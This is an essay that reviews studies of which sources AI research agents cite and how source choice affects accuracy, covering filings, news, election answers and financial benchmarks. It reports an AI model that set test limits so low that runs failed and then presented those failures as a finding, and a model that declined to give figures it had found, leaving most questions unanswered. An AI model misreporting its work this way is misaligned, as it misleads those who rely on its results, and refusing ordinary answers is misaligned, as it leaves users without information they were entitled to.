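In early 2019, it was reasonable to doubt the newspaper. Important evidence came from anonymous sources, and Wirecard denied the story and accused the reporters of working with short sellers. The authorities seemed to take the company's side. BaFin banned short selling of Wirecard's shares and opened investigations into two journalists and ten short sellers, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*. Munich prosecutors also opened an investigation into a Financial Times journalist after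 an investor complained, the German broadcaster DW reported. An agent that ranked sources by official standing would probably have believed Wirecard.

A signed filing is generally easier to check than a report that relies on unnamed sources. Named people are responsible for the filing and can face penalties for false statements, and readers can compare its totals with the notes and with earlier filings. Readers can't check a figure from "a person familiar with the matter" this way, and that person may misremember it, leave out how it was computed, or have a reason to mislead. Short sellers, for example, make money if people believe a damaging story. McCrum used them mainly for leads, but he once linked to a dossier that some of them had written, and the legal threats that followed stalled his coverage for more than a year.

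These checks can show that a company reported a figure and that it fits the rest of the accounts, but they can't show that the figure is true. Ordinary readers could confirm that Wirecard claimed to have the cash but had no way to find out whether it existed, and even its auditor, EY, approved the accounts for years before refusing.

A report is easier to check when it includes documents or details that others can verify, such as the address in Manila. An agent answering a question about Wirecard's revenue in late 2019 could have given the company's figure, said that the Financial Times had published documents disputing it, and noted that Wirecard called those documents fakes. That would have been more useful than choosing between the two sources, because the facts weren't yet settled.

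Wirecard is easy to cite because the reporters turned out to be right, so it can't show how often investigative reports are more accurate than the accounts they challenge. To measure that, researchers would have to collect such reports before anyone knew the outcome, including the ones that later proved wrong.

### Matching questions to sources

| Question | Where to look first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
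| What were a listed company's revenue and profit last year? | Form 10-K | Later corrections, including any under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K |
| What is one product's profit margin? | The segment note in Form 10-K | Whether the product is a segment; if not, its margin may not be public |
| Did a company's AI system cause a particular incident? | News reports and incident databases | The company's response and any court records |
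| How much did the incident cost the company? | Forms 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K | Whether the loss was large enough for the company to report |
| What is a private company's revenue? | News reports, or a public registry if the law requires accounts | The period and the accounting basis |
| Are a company's accounts false? | Investigative reports, followed by findings from auditors, regulators or courts | Whether the reporters published documents, and how the company responded |
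| How many generators may a data center install? | The air permit | Later amendments and permits for other buildings |
| Which company will use the data center? | Local news reports | Whether the name comes from an official, a document or an unnamed source |

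## Which sources do agents find, read and cite?

Agents comparing Microsoft and Alphabet don't always start with annual reports, though these are an obvious place to start. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, gave two agents this task in October 2026. One opened official documents, searched within them and cited mostly company filings. The other opened no pages and cited 391 different sources over 18 reports.

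Sharma and Suchdev could see this difference because they kept separate records of what the searches returned, what the agents opened and what the reports cited. Many studies count only citations. If a filing isn't cited, the search may never have returned it, the agent may have left it unopened, or the agent may have read it and cited something else.

### Two agents comparing the same companies

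The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. Both could search the web and open pages. The prompts included a request to cite sources but didn't specify which kind.

| Over 18 reports | OpenAI agent | Anthropic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 247 | 203 |
| Search results, counting repeats | 1,777 | 1,890 |
| Pages opened | Official documents | None |
| Different sources cited | 21 | 391 |
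| Sources cited per report, on average | 7 | 35 |
| Average overlap in sources between two reports | 44% | 5% |

Each agent received about 100 search results per report, so the number of results can't explain why one cited five times as many sources as the other. The kind of results might explain part of the difference, because the two companies run different search tools and OpenAI's may have ranked filings higher. The study didn't sort the returned pages by type, so it can't rule this out.

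Overlap is the number of sources two reports share, divided by the number of distinct sources across the two. For two OpenAI reports with seven sources each, an overlap of 44% means they share about four. For two Anthropic reports with 35 each, 5% means they share three or four. Both agents therefore repeated about the same number of sources, but the Anthropic agent also cited some 30 others that changed almost completely from one report to the next. Checking both of its reports would mean reading close to 70 sources.

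The OpenAI agent took 94% of its citations from nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. These sources work well for questions about revenue or capital spending, but they would miss most of what companies leave out of their filings. Sharma and Suchdev didn't check whether the financial claims in the reports were correct, so their results don't show which agent did the better research.

The OpenAI agent's records also show that it ran 22 searches within pages, most often for "capital expenditures". In one run it searched for "additions to property and equipment", the line in Microsoft's cash-flow statement that leaves out finance leases. Two runs could therefore cite the same filing but report different amounts for capital spending. Readers couldn't tell which line each run used, because the citations give the document's address but not the passage.

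### Changing the request

Users often tell an agent what matters to them, and this might lead it to different sources. To test this, Sharma and Suchdev added a sentence to two-thirds of the prompts. Half of these sentences asked for special attention to long-term growth and half to resilience.

Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it as requested, but the reports' sources changed much less than their focus. For each agent, the researchers measured how much more alike two reports' sources were when the prompts matched than when they differed. They shuffled the prompt labels among the reports 5,000 times and counted how often chance produced a gap at least as large. Because they ran 46 tests, they applied a correction that required stronger evidence from each one.

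After that correction, neither agent showed a detectable difference in the pages its searches returned or the pages it cited. The OpenAI agent showed no sign of a difference even before the correction, and it used the same few documents whether it was writing about growth or resilience.

The evidence for the Anthropic agent is less clear. Its search queries changed with the request. Reports with the same priority shared 41% of their search words, against 33% for reports with different priorities, and none of the 5,000 shuffles produced a gap that large. The pages its searches returned also differed somewhat, by an amount that would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. That would be strong evidence from a single test, but it isn't enough when the study ran 46. With only six reports per prompt, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

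Credit ratings show how such an effect might work. In four of its six resilience runs, the Anthropic agent searched for the companies' credit ratings, cited pages that gave them and used the ratings to judge the companies. No other report mentioned credit ratings. So a request can add a few new sources while most of the list still varies at random.

### Election questions

Models also differ in the type of source they tend to use. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five AI models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from October 17 to November 3, 2026. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model per race per day. The question was simple and open-ended, so each model had to choose whether to give voters voting dates, the candidates' positions or the latest polls.

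The models differed in what they searched for. Claude looked for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely looked for polls and searched mainly for positions, while Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also used Wikipedia and polls. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

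GPT's preference for official pages doesn't show that it reads filings. State election offices publish dates, rules and lists of candidates, while Senate candidates report their donations and spending to the Federal Election Commission. A general question about a race gives a model little reason to look there. A campaign site is a primary source for a candidate's promises, much as a press release is for a company's headline revenue, but in both cases the publisher chooses what to include.

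Among news outlets, GPT cited AP most often, Claude cited Yahoo, Gemini cited PBS and Grok cited the New York Times. Yahoo republishes many stories from other outlets, so a Yahoo citation can point to a copy. If GPT cites an AP story and Claude cites the same story on Yahoo, a reader may mistake the two citations for independent reports.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Without a baseline for how much a single model's sources vary, this doesn't show that each model has its own view of the election. Sharma and Suchdev's Anthropic agent shared only 5% of its sources between its own reports, so low overlap can come from variation within one model as well as from differences between models. The contrast between GPT and Claude in their use of government sites is better evidence that models differ, because random variation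 would largely average out over thousands of answers.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the company NewsGuard audited 168 answers about the 2026 elections from seven chatbots. It found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells reliability labels for news sources, and the share could depend heavily on which races it chose. Still, the result shows why a site's name and appearance are poor guides to who is behind it.

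The other study, Gardner's (2026) *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, is much larger. It reported 1,571,181 citations in 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms, or about ten per answer.

### Financial reports

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from JPMorganChase, grades the websites that agents cite when they write about companies. The researchers collected 100 professional research reports on 25 large US companies, written by two research firms and covering two quarters of fiscal 2025. They then had agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write matching reports in each firm's format, and told them to use only information from before the professional report's publication date.

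They sorted the cited websites into high-trust and low-trust groups. Separately, they had a language model compare each claim with the page the agent cited for it.

| Agent | Low-trust citations, firm A's format | Low-trust citations, firm B's format | Supported claims, firm A's format | Supported claims, firm B's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.8% | 16.9% | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Perplexity | 25.4% | 22.8% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
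| Gemini | 39.0% | 40.6% | 69.6% | 45.0% |
| Grok | 45.2% | 34.7% | 53.2% | 40.6% |

Haque and colleagues use "factuality" to mean the share of claims supported by the cited page, whether or not those claims are true. If an agent copies a wrong number from an aggregator and cites that page, the claim counts as supported, but a correct number with the wrong link counts as a hallucination.

The agents that cited fewer low-trust sites generally had more supported claims, but the four agents also differed in their models and search tools, so better sources may not be the reason. Gemini scored low in firm B's format because the checker couldn't verify 43.3% of its claims. The links for those claims were too general, led to pages whose content changes, or didn't open. The checker looked for and failed to find only 11.7% of Gemini's claims, close to OpenAI's 10.8%.

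In firm A's format, numeric claims were supported less often than other claims for all four agents. Depending on the agent, 14% to 24% of the unsupported numeric claims were figures of the kind that appear in financial statements. An agent could have checked many of these figures against a 10-K or 10-Q.

The trust groups can't show how often the agents used filings, because the high-trust group includes Reuters and CNBC as well as the SEC's website and companies' investor pages. In firm A's format, 88% of OpenAI's citations were high-trust, but those could be mostly filings or mostly news. The low-trust group includes the social network X and two sites that compile financial data, Macrotrends and Investing.com.

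The rule for recognizing investor pages looks for web addresses that begin with "investor." or "ir.", but Microsoft posts its earnings releases under microsoft.com and Alphabet uses abc.xyz. The rule would therefore miss two of the most closely watched companies unless the researchers added those addresses separately.

The agents in this test ran on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their makers have since replaced several times, so the percentages describe 2025 products. The problem with the trust groups would remain with any model.

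### Summaries in place of originals

Agents that write about academic research can also rely on summaries instead of the original work. For *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025) had OpenAI's and Google's research tools write surveys of language technology for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya. The tools relied mostly on existing surveys and summaries, and tended to link to social media such as Facebook and Reddit. Google's tool often left sources it had consulted out of its citations. The study covered only six reports, which the researchers graded themselves, and Tonja had co-written the Ethiopian survey used as a reference.

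An earlier test found that AI search tools often failed to identify a news article from an excerpt. For *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, published by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University in March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar gave eight tools excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Some linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the publisher's own page. The products have changed a great deal since then, so the error rate is only of historical interest, but Claude's frequent use of Yahoo in 2026 suggests that AI tools may still use copies in place of originals.

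There is little evidence about which sources agents use to research data centers. Epoch AI, which maintains a database of data centers, has tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the output by the standards expected of human employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

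Scores like these can't show whether a model used a permit, a satellite image or a news story to analyze a data center. A model might copy the right capacity from a good article, or find the right permit and add up the generators incorrectly.

Hong and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their word limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. An agent makes the same kind of error when it can't open a filing and concludes that the company didn't disclose the figure.

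### Possible reasons for agents' choices

These studies include a controlled test of only one possible cause, the sentence about growth or resilience, which had no detectable effect on sources. The evidence for the other causes is weaker.

The order of the evidence probably matters. Sharma and Suchdev cite DeepHalluBench, a benchmark whose developers found that agents favored evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. If a search engine lists news stories above filings, an agent might rely more on the news. It might also prefer a figure that ten aggregators have copied to a different figure that appears in a single filing. Both inferences are conjecture, but researchers could test them by giving an agent the same results in a different order.

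An agent's queries may also affect which sources it cites. Claude searched for polls more than GPT did, and polls were among the sources it cited. But the same model wrote the queries and chose the citations, so a general tendency to favor news could explain both.

Researchers have measured how often blocked pages stop an agent, but not how blocking changes the sources it uses. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, defenses against automated reading stopped one agent at about 8% of its steps. The newsletter Anchor Change argues that when news organizations block AI companies, models use whatever sources remain open, including propaganda. It cites a finding by Forum AI that about 15% of chatbot responses cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. The explanation is plausible, but the 15% figure doesn't test it, because models might have cited those outlets even without the blocking.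 Comparing citations before and after a large publisher blocked access would give stronger evidence.

Blocking doesn't always keep an article out of an answer, either. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it shouldn't have been able to reach, possibly because it found copies elsewhere. Grok frequently cites the New York Times despite its paywall, but citation counts don't show whether it read the full articles or only the headlines and summaries in its search results.

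Official pages can also disappear. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that when Brennan Center researchers tested chatbots on election questions, many of the broken links in the answers led to government sources. The Trump administration had removed various publications on election security. If an official page is gone, a model may have only a news story to cite. Company filings are less likely to disappear because EDGAR keeps old ones online.

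The OpenAI agent had a tool for finding words within a page, and it ran 20 of its 22 such searches in the nine documents that it cited under every prompt. The tool may have made long filings, such as annual reports, easier to use, but nobody tested whether the agent would cite fewer of them without it. Length can't be the main reason the Anthropic agent opened nothing, because it didn't open short pages either.

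A likelier reason is that the agent's search results already contained enough text. The excerpts in its citations show that it had some text from pages it had not opened. This is also conjecture, because the records contain the agent's actions but not its reasons. Researchers could test it by cutting each search result to a title and one line, then counting how many pages the agent opens.

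## How much does the choice of source change the accuracy of an answer?

Two agents that use different sources can still give the same answer. If one copies Microsoft's revenue from a wire story and the other copies it from a 10-Q, the figures will differ only by rounding. In the JPMorganChase benchmark, agents that cite fewer low-trust sites tend to make better-supported claims, but some other difference between the agents may be the cause. To measure the effect of the source, researchers have to change only the source.

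### What a fair test needs

The simplest fair test is to have a model answer the same question twice, once from a news report and once from the matching filing. The question might be how much cash Microsoft spent on property and equipment from July to September 2026. The filing's cash-flow statement gives the answer, $39.4 billion. Herrera's Fortune story gives only a $45.2 billion total that includes finance leases, so a model that reads it can either repeat the wrong number or reply that the story doesn't give the figure. Comparing the model's accuracy with each source over several hundred questions would show how much the choice of source matters.

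Both runs need the same model, the same wording and the same limits on time, searches and text. Each question also needs several runs with each source, because a model can change its answer from one run to the next.

The choice of questions can determine which source scores better. Questions drawn from filings favor filings, and in the study by Chincholikar and Chawla, drawing incidents from news coverage made filings seem to contain little. A fair set would include facts that appear in both kinds of source and facts that appear in only one, and the benchmark would report results for each group separately. Its designers should also check the reference answers against a second source, because otherwise an agent gets credit for repeating a mistake in the first. The grader should mark only whether the answer is right, not whether its source is respectable.

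Giving a model the documents tests how well it can answer from them. Letting it search also tests whether it can find them. Searching is closer to real use, but it makes a wrong answer harder to explain.

None of the experiments below meets all these conditions, and none gave a model a news report in one run and the matching filing in another. The closest compared web search with a database, or a filing with a summary of it.

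### Web search and a financial database

In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) tested agents on 500 questions, each asking for one number that a company had disclosed. Both work at Daloopa, which sells a database of figures from SEC filings, earnings releases and investor presentations, and they took the questions from that database. One question asks for the value of the raw materials and supplies that Covestro, a German chemicals company, held at the end of 2020 (€537 million). Another asks how many theater systems of a particular type Imax had in its new backlog at the end of 2018 (ten).

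Three models answered the questions with web search alone, then with web search plus tools for looking up figures in Daloopa's database. Each did so at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, which makes 12 configurations. Two more configurations used a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always had the database and scored 81.8% and 86.0%.

| Model | Reasoning | Web search only | With the database | Gap in points |
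|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Lower | 23.0% | 88.0% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Higher | 19.8% | 90.8% | 71.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Lower | 51.2% | 80.2% | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Higher | 70.8% | 89.2% | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Lower | 64.0% | 86.6% | 22.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Higher | 69.2% | 90.6% | 21.4 |

Each row compares the same model on the same questions, with a limit of two minutes per question. The margin of error on each score is about four points or less, so the gaps are too large to be due to chance. Kim and Huang emphasize a 71-point gap, but it applies to only one model. For the other two, the database added 18 to 29 points.

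Claude's gap was so large partly because, with web search alone, it gave no answer to 55% of the questions, in many cases after finding relevant information. GPT-5.2 gave no answer to 8% and Gemini to less than 1%. In one example, a search result stated a company's quarterly revenue, but Claude declined to confirm the figure because it couldn't check a primary source. Caution about where a figure comes from is reasonable, but the benchmark scored declining to answer the same as giving a wrong number.

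Giving up explains only part of the gap. Of the questions each model answered, Claude got about 44% right (19.8% of all questions) and GPT-5.2 got about 77% right. Kim and Huang attribute 35 points of the gap to giving up and the other 36 to Claude's search tool, which returned short extracts instead of full pages. That split is uncertain because the paper describes the competing tools inconsistently. According to the main text, OpenAI's and Google's tools can open full pages and read tables in PDFs, but according to an appendix, web search was limited to extracts for every model. Either way, both parts of the split concern how easily an agent could obtain and use a number, not who published it.

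The time limit may also have widened the gap. Claude averaged 12.3 searches per question, compared with 4.1 for Gemini, and sometimes ran out of time.

The database also had an advantage in coverage. The reference answers came from it, so it was certain to contain all of them, while a search engine might never find a ten-unit entry in Imax's backlog. The bias lies mainly in the choice of questions. The reference answers are probably sound, because Kim and Huang left out figures that Daloopa had calculated or that nobody had checked by hand, and each remaining answer traces to a cell in a source document.

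Provenance may account for some of the remaining difference, but the experiment can't show how much. Daloopa is itself an aggregator, though a careful one, so the highest scores came from copies of companies' figures, not the original documents. With web search, an agent could have taken its answer from a filing, a news report or another aggregator, and Kim and Huang don't give the accuracy for each. Easier access and guaranteed coverage probably both helped the database. If so, provenance added less than 18 to 29 points to the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and it may have added nothing. Kim and Huang published every search and lookup the agents made, so other researchers could sort the web answers by source and compare their accuracy.

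Even with the database, agents often took a figure from the wrong period. Kim and Huang reviewed 524 wrong answers from the eight configurations that had the database and attributed 501 of them to agent error. Of these 501, 43% used the wrong period, 17% used a similar but incorrect measure, such as gross production instead of net production, and 10% used the wrong field, such as a year-to-date total instead of a quarterly one. In another 7%, the agent got the sign wrong.

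Many of the period errors came from the database's labels. Daloopa names a fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the year from April 2022 to March 2023 is "2022FY". Agents that assumed the label used the ending year queried "2023FY" and received figures for the following year. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 with higher reasoning, answered about 96% of questions correctly for companies whose fiscal year ended in December and 65% for those whose year ended in March, although the March group had only 17 questions.

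Forecasts caused similar trouble. In March 2021, the software company Domo forecast revenue of at least $56.5 million for the first quarter of its 2022 fiscal year, and later gave a forecast of $60 million. Daloopa files a forecast under the period in which the company announced it, so an agent that looked under the quarter being forecast would find the later number. A reader of two news stories about Domo could make the same mistake, because both would be about the same quarter.

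Kim and Huang didn't similarly analyze the errors that agents made with web search alone. That analysis would have been more useful for judging news reports, because it could have shown whether agents copied rounded figures, used outdated stories or found nothing.

Another data vendor, RavenPack, found a much smaller gap. In *We gave Claude the same 8 financial research tasks twice*, the company had Claude write eight reports using web search and eight using the company's own data service. The tasks included a risk assessment of Tesla and a summary of Home Depot's earnings. The reports that used the data service scored 82% overall, compared with 76% for the web search reports.

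The overall score reflects the quality of the sources as well as the accuracy of the answers. One of its seven components, worth 12% of the total, is a grade for where the data came from. The data service led by 21 points on that component, which accounts for about 2.5 points of the 6-point gap. On factual accuracy alone, the scores were 81% and 77%, and RavenPack found no outright fabrications in either set.

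That four-point difference is small compared with the change in sources. Filings and verified transcripts made up 39% of citations when Claude used the data service and 14% when it used web search. The result suggests that Claude could often get its facts right from the financial press and aggregators, but eight tasks are too few to be confident of that. RavenPack sells the data service, which won the comparison, and the article doesn't say who graded the reports. The service also supplied same-day share prices and data on fund holdings that the web reports lacked, so the source of the figures wasn't the only difference between the two sets of reports.

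### A filing and a summary of it

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) came closer to a fair test in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* by keeping the model and the question the same and changing only the text. They used 297 transcripts of earnings calls and the management discussion, in which executives explain the quarter's results, from 300 quarterly filings by large US companies.

An AI model read each document and estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5% over the next quarter (bear), gain more than 5% (bull) or finish in between (neutral). These labels correspond roughly to sell, buy and hold, although the prompt told the model not to give a full investment recommendation. A different model then reduced the document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length, and the first model judged the company again from those alone.

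The table shows how often the most likely outcome changed when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the judgments.

| What the model read the second time | Changed judgments, filings | Changed judgments, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The same document again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| An ordinary 20-point summary | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary written to keep comparisons and caveats | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| The better of two such summaries, after checks against the document | 20.3% | 18.5% |

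For filings, an ordinary summary changed the judgment three times as often as a rerun did. The researchers repeated the test with a second judging model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaged over the two models, an ordinary summary changed 31.5% of judgments on filings and 24.9% on earnings calls, compared with 7.0% and 5.7% for a rerun. The summary itself therefore probably changed more than 20 of every 100 judgments on filings.

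Missing context seems to explain part of the effect. Facts that help a reader interpret a result, such as comparisons and caveats, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Lee and colleagues took the summaries that had changed the model's judgment and added back omitted facts of this kind. This restored the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added boilerplate or random facts from the same filing.

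In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers described Golden Dome, a US missile-defense project, as an opportunity they couldn't yet quantify, and warned that older programs might still cause problems. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of growth and left out the warning. The judging model chose "neutral" after reading the full transcript but "bull" after reading that summary.

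The instructions for the ordinary summary made such losses more likely. They required exactly one fact in each bullet point, so the summary had to put a growth rate and the reason for it in separate bullets or leave one out. With instructions to keep comparisons and caveats, the share of changed judgments on filings fell from 33.0% to 21.3%. For earnings calls, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

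At around 250 words, these summaries are about as long as a short wire story, and like news reports, they tend to keep headline results and drop the details that explain them. Xinhua, for example, reported the 73% rise in Microsoft's contracted revenue but left out the much slower growth in the part due within a year.

But a reporter can also add information that the filing lacks, such as analysts' forecasts. A story that compares Microsoft's capital spending with those forecasts might justifiably change a model's judgment. News stories also connect facts in sentences, which the ordinary summaries mostly couldn't do. The experiment shows that shortening a filing can change what a model concludes from it, but the 33% figure may be too high or too low for news reports. Running the same test with published stories about the same quarters would give a figure for news reports.

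A changed judgment isn't necessarily wrong, because nobody knew the right answer when the documents came out. Lee and colleagues also tried the summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, where they could compare the forecasts with actual returns. The forecasts were less accurate with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but more accurate with the checked summaries, by 8.3% on a measure of how well they ranked companies. So a summary can sometimes be a better source than the full document. This evidence is hard to assess, because the researchers withheld the underlying figures and the product sometimes went back to the full document when a summary changed its judgment.

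### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used news reports as the source of reference answers in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over two weeks in February 2026, they turned stories from six regional BBC services in six languages into 2,100 multiple-choice questions, usually within a day of publication. Six chatbots with web search each answered every question.

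The chatbots answered 88.1% of the questions correctly on average, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiple choice made the task easier. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer without answer options.

The researchers had three language models classify the 1,497 wrong answers.

| Main causes of error | Wrong answers | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
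|---|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Relied on a different source with different details | 490 | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. The exact shares are uncertain, because the three models' classifications all matched in only 54.5% of cases. But errors from finding nothing useful or relying on a different source outnumbered misreadings by more than 20 to 1, so the broad pattern probably holds.

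The errors most relevant to news reports and filings are those that occurred when a chatbot used a different source from the BBC. For example, a BBC Hindi story gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language shipping reports gave 10% to 12%. Chatbots that used the shipping reports had read them correctly, but the benchmark marked their answers wrong. The 3.9% in the table measures how often a chatbot's source disagreed with the BBC, and in some of those cases the other source may have been right.

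The reference answers sometimes depended on the BBC's exact wording. One story described the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles long, which is about 4,020 kilometers. The usual figure, 4,096 kilometers, was a separate option that Suzgun and colleagues counted as wrong. A similar mismatch can arise when a benchmark takes its reference answers from filings and an agent gives a rounded figure from the news.

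Chatbots could answer most questions correctly without citing the original story. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC but got 90.4% of the questions right, and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and got 85.0% right. Much of the information was evidently available elsewhere, which also fits RavenPack's small difference in factual accuracy.

Without search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 points. The chatbots still answered 51% to 61% correctly, far more than the 20% expected from guessing, because some questions concerned people and events covered in their training data. Only access to search changed, so the comparison is good evidence that search mattered, but it doesn't show which sources the correct answers depended on.

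The wording of a question can matter as much as access to a source. The researchers also asked four of the chatbots 100 questions in English that contained a false detail, such as a statistic attributed to the wrong organization. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The questions were deliberately misleading, so the drop overstates the effect of ordinary mistakes. Still, someone who asks for "fiscal 2025" revenue but means the calendar year could get a wrong answer from an accurate filing.

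The chatbots in this test are no longer current, and their makers may have improved the models and search tools. The Hindi results suggest that search tools could make a large difference. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and at least 88.9% in every other language. The chatbots understood Hindi well, but they often failed to find the Hindi story and used an English source on the same subject.

### Errors with the filing in hand

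An agent can find the right document and still give a wrong answer. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents official documents and no web access. Each agent wrote a memo on each of 30 companies for each of 12 quarters, using the 10-Q or 10-K, the earnings release and sometimes slides or transcripts. A program then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents.

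| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims the documents contradicted | Memos with at least one such claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% |

Even at an error rate below 2%, a memo of about 50 claims can contain an error, and a reader can't tell which claim is wrong. Errors tended to occur in the same memos. If each claim in a Codex memo had a 1.77% chance of being wrong, independent of the others, about 68% of the memos would have contained an error, almost twice the actual share. Most had no errors, while 25 had six or more.

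About a third of Codex's errors were statements that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. A memo on Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. A benchmark that credits agents for saying a figure isn't available therefore needs to check that the figure is missing.

The true error rates could be higher. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 188 of 200 contradictions, so most of the errors it found were real, but the paper still has placeholders where it should report how many errors the program missed. The program also left between 5% and 11% of claims unresolved, depending on the agent. Some of these may have been wrong, such as claims about events after the end of the quarter, which the documents wouldn't be expected to cover.

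An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely also found that the model confused similar terms, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. For Microsoft's July–September 2026 quarter, that mistake would turn $18.6 billion of free cash flow into $58 billion. In other cases, the model used the right document but copied a number from the wrong row of a table.

Financial Datasets' *We tested 6 LLMs on SEC filing extraction* describes how an agent can choose the wrong number when a document contains several that look right. The company, which sells financial data, tested three models, each at two reasoning settings, on 60 earnings releases from 12 companies. It asked them for industry-specific measures, such as how full an airline's planes were.

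Between 95.3% and 99.3% of the values that the models extracted were correct, but the models found only 73% to 83% of the values they were looking for. Most of the errors fell into a few types:

- **Wrong period.** One company reported monthly and quarterly figures side by side, and a model regularly took the monthly figure.
- **Subtotal for total.** At lower reasoning settings, models sometimes took part of a figure instead of the whole.
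- **Wrong accounting basis.** Property companies often report a measure both for all the businesses they control and for only the share they own. Models sometimes chose the wrong one.
- **Wrong segment.** Asked for "segment margin" at a company with several segments, models chose different ones in different quarters.

More reasoning helped in some of these cases, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the insurance company's releases from 74% to 100%. Clearer instructions also helped. However, the accuracy figures may overstate how well an agent would do on a new company's release, because Financial Datasets refined its instructions over ten rounds on the same 60 releases it used to measure accuracy.

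These errors limit the accuracy an agent can gain from better sources. A filing often contains more versions of a number than a news story does, so an agent is more likely to pick the wrong one. A wire story that reports only the quarterly total can be safer for a question about that total, if the reporter chose the right figure.

Harder questions require several filings and some financial judgment. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* has 927 such questions, written at the level of a junior investment banker, and its published scores come from a private set of 450. Agents can search EDGAR and the web, read pages, look up share prices and use a calculator. Three language models grade each answer against a list of required points. An answer that misses an essential point gets no credit, and one that misses only minor points gets partial credit.

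As of June 9, 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest score at 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 56.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 53.9%. No model answered more than about 46% of the questions perfectly. Models released since then may score higher.

The best scores were above 70% for analyzing a company's earnings, but only 45% to 50% for tasks such as reconciling GAAP and non-GAAP figures. No AI model scored above 23% on building financial models or comparing past acquisitions. Low scores on those tasks reflect mistakes in calculation and method as well as in reading, so they can't be compared directly with the error rates for memos or earnings releases.

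Every agent in the benchmark had both EDGAR and web search, so the scores don't show which source was more useful. Weaker models used web search more, but this doesn't show that it lowered their accuracy, because a model that has trouble with a question may keep searching.

One question was whether Centene, a health insurer, had to pay rebates to its policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers generally owe rebates if they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan. An agent calculated that Centene as a whole had spent 86.2% in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025. It added that the rules apply to plans in individual states, and that some of Centene's plans did owe rebates.

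The agent said that Centene's 10-K listed $294 million payable under these rules at the end of 2025, and that a Missouri Independent story reported $87.5 million in rebates to Missouri policyholders. According to the reference answer, Centene owed no rebate in either year, so the agent failed two checks and scored 60%. If the agent reported its sources correctly, its answer was more accurate than the reference answer. Vals AI designed its questions to have a single, unambiguous answer, but this one could refer to either the company as a whole or its individual plans.

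## How can a benchmark record where its reference answers come from?

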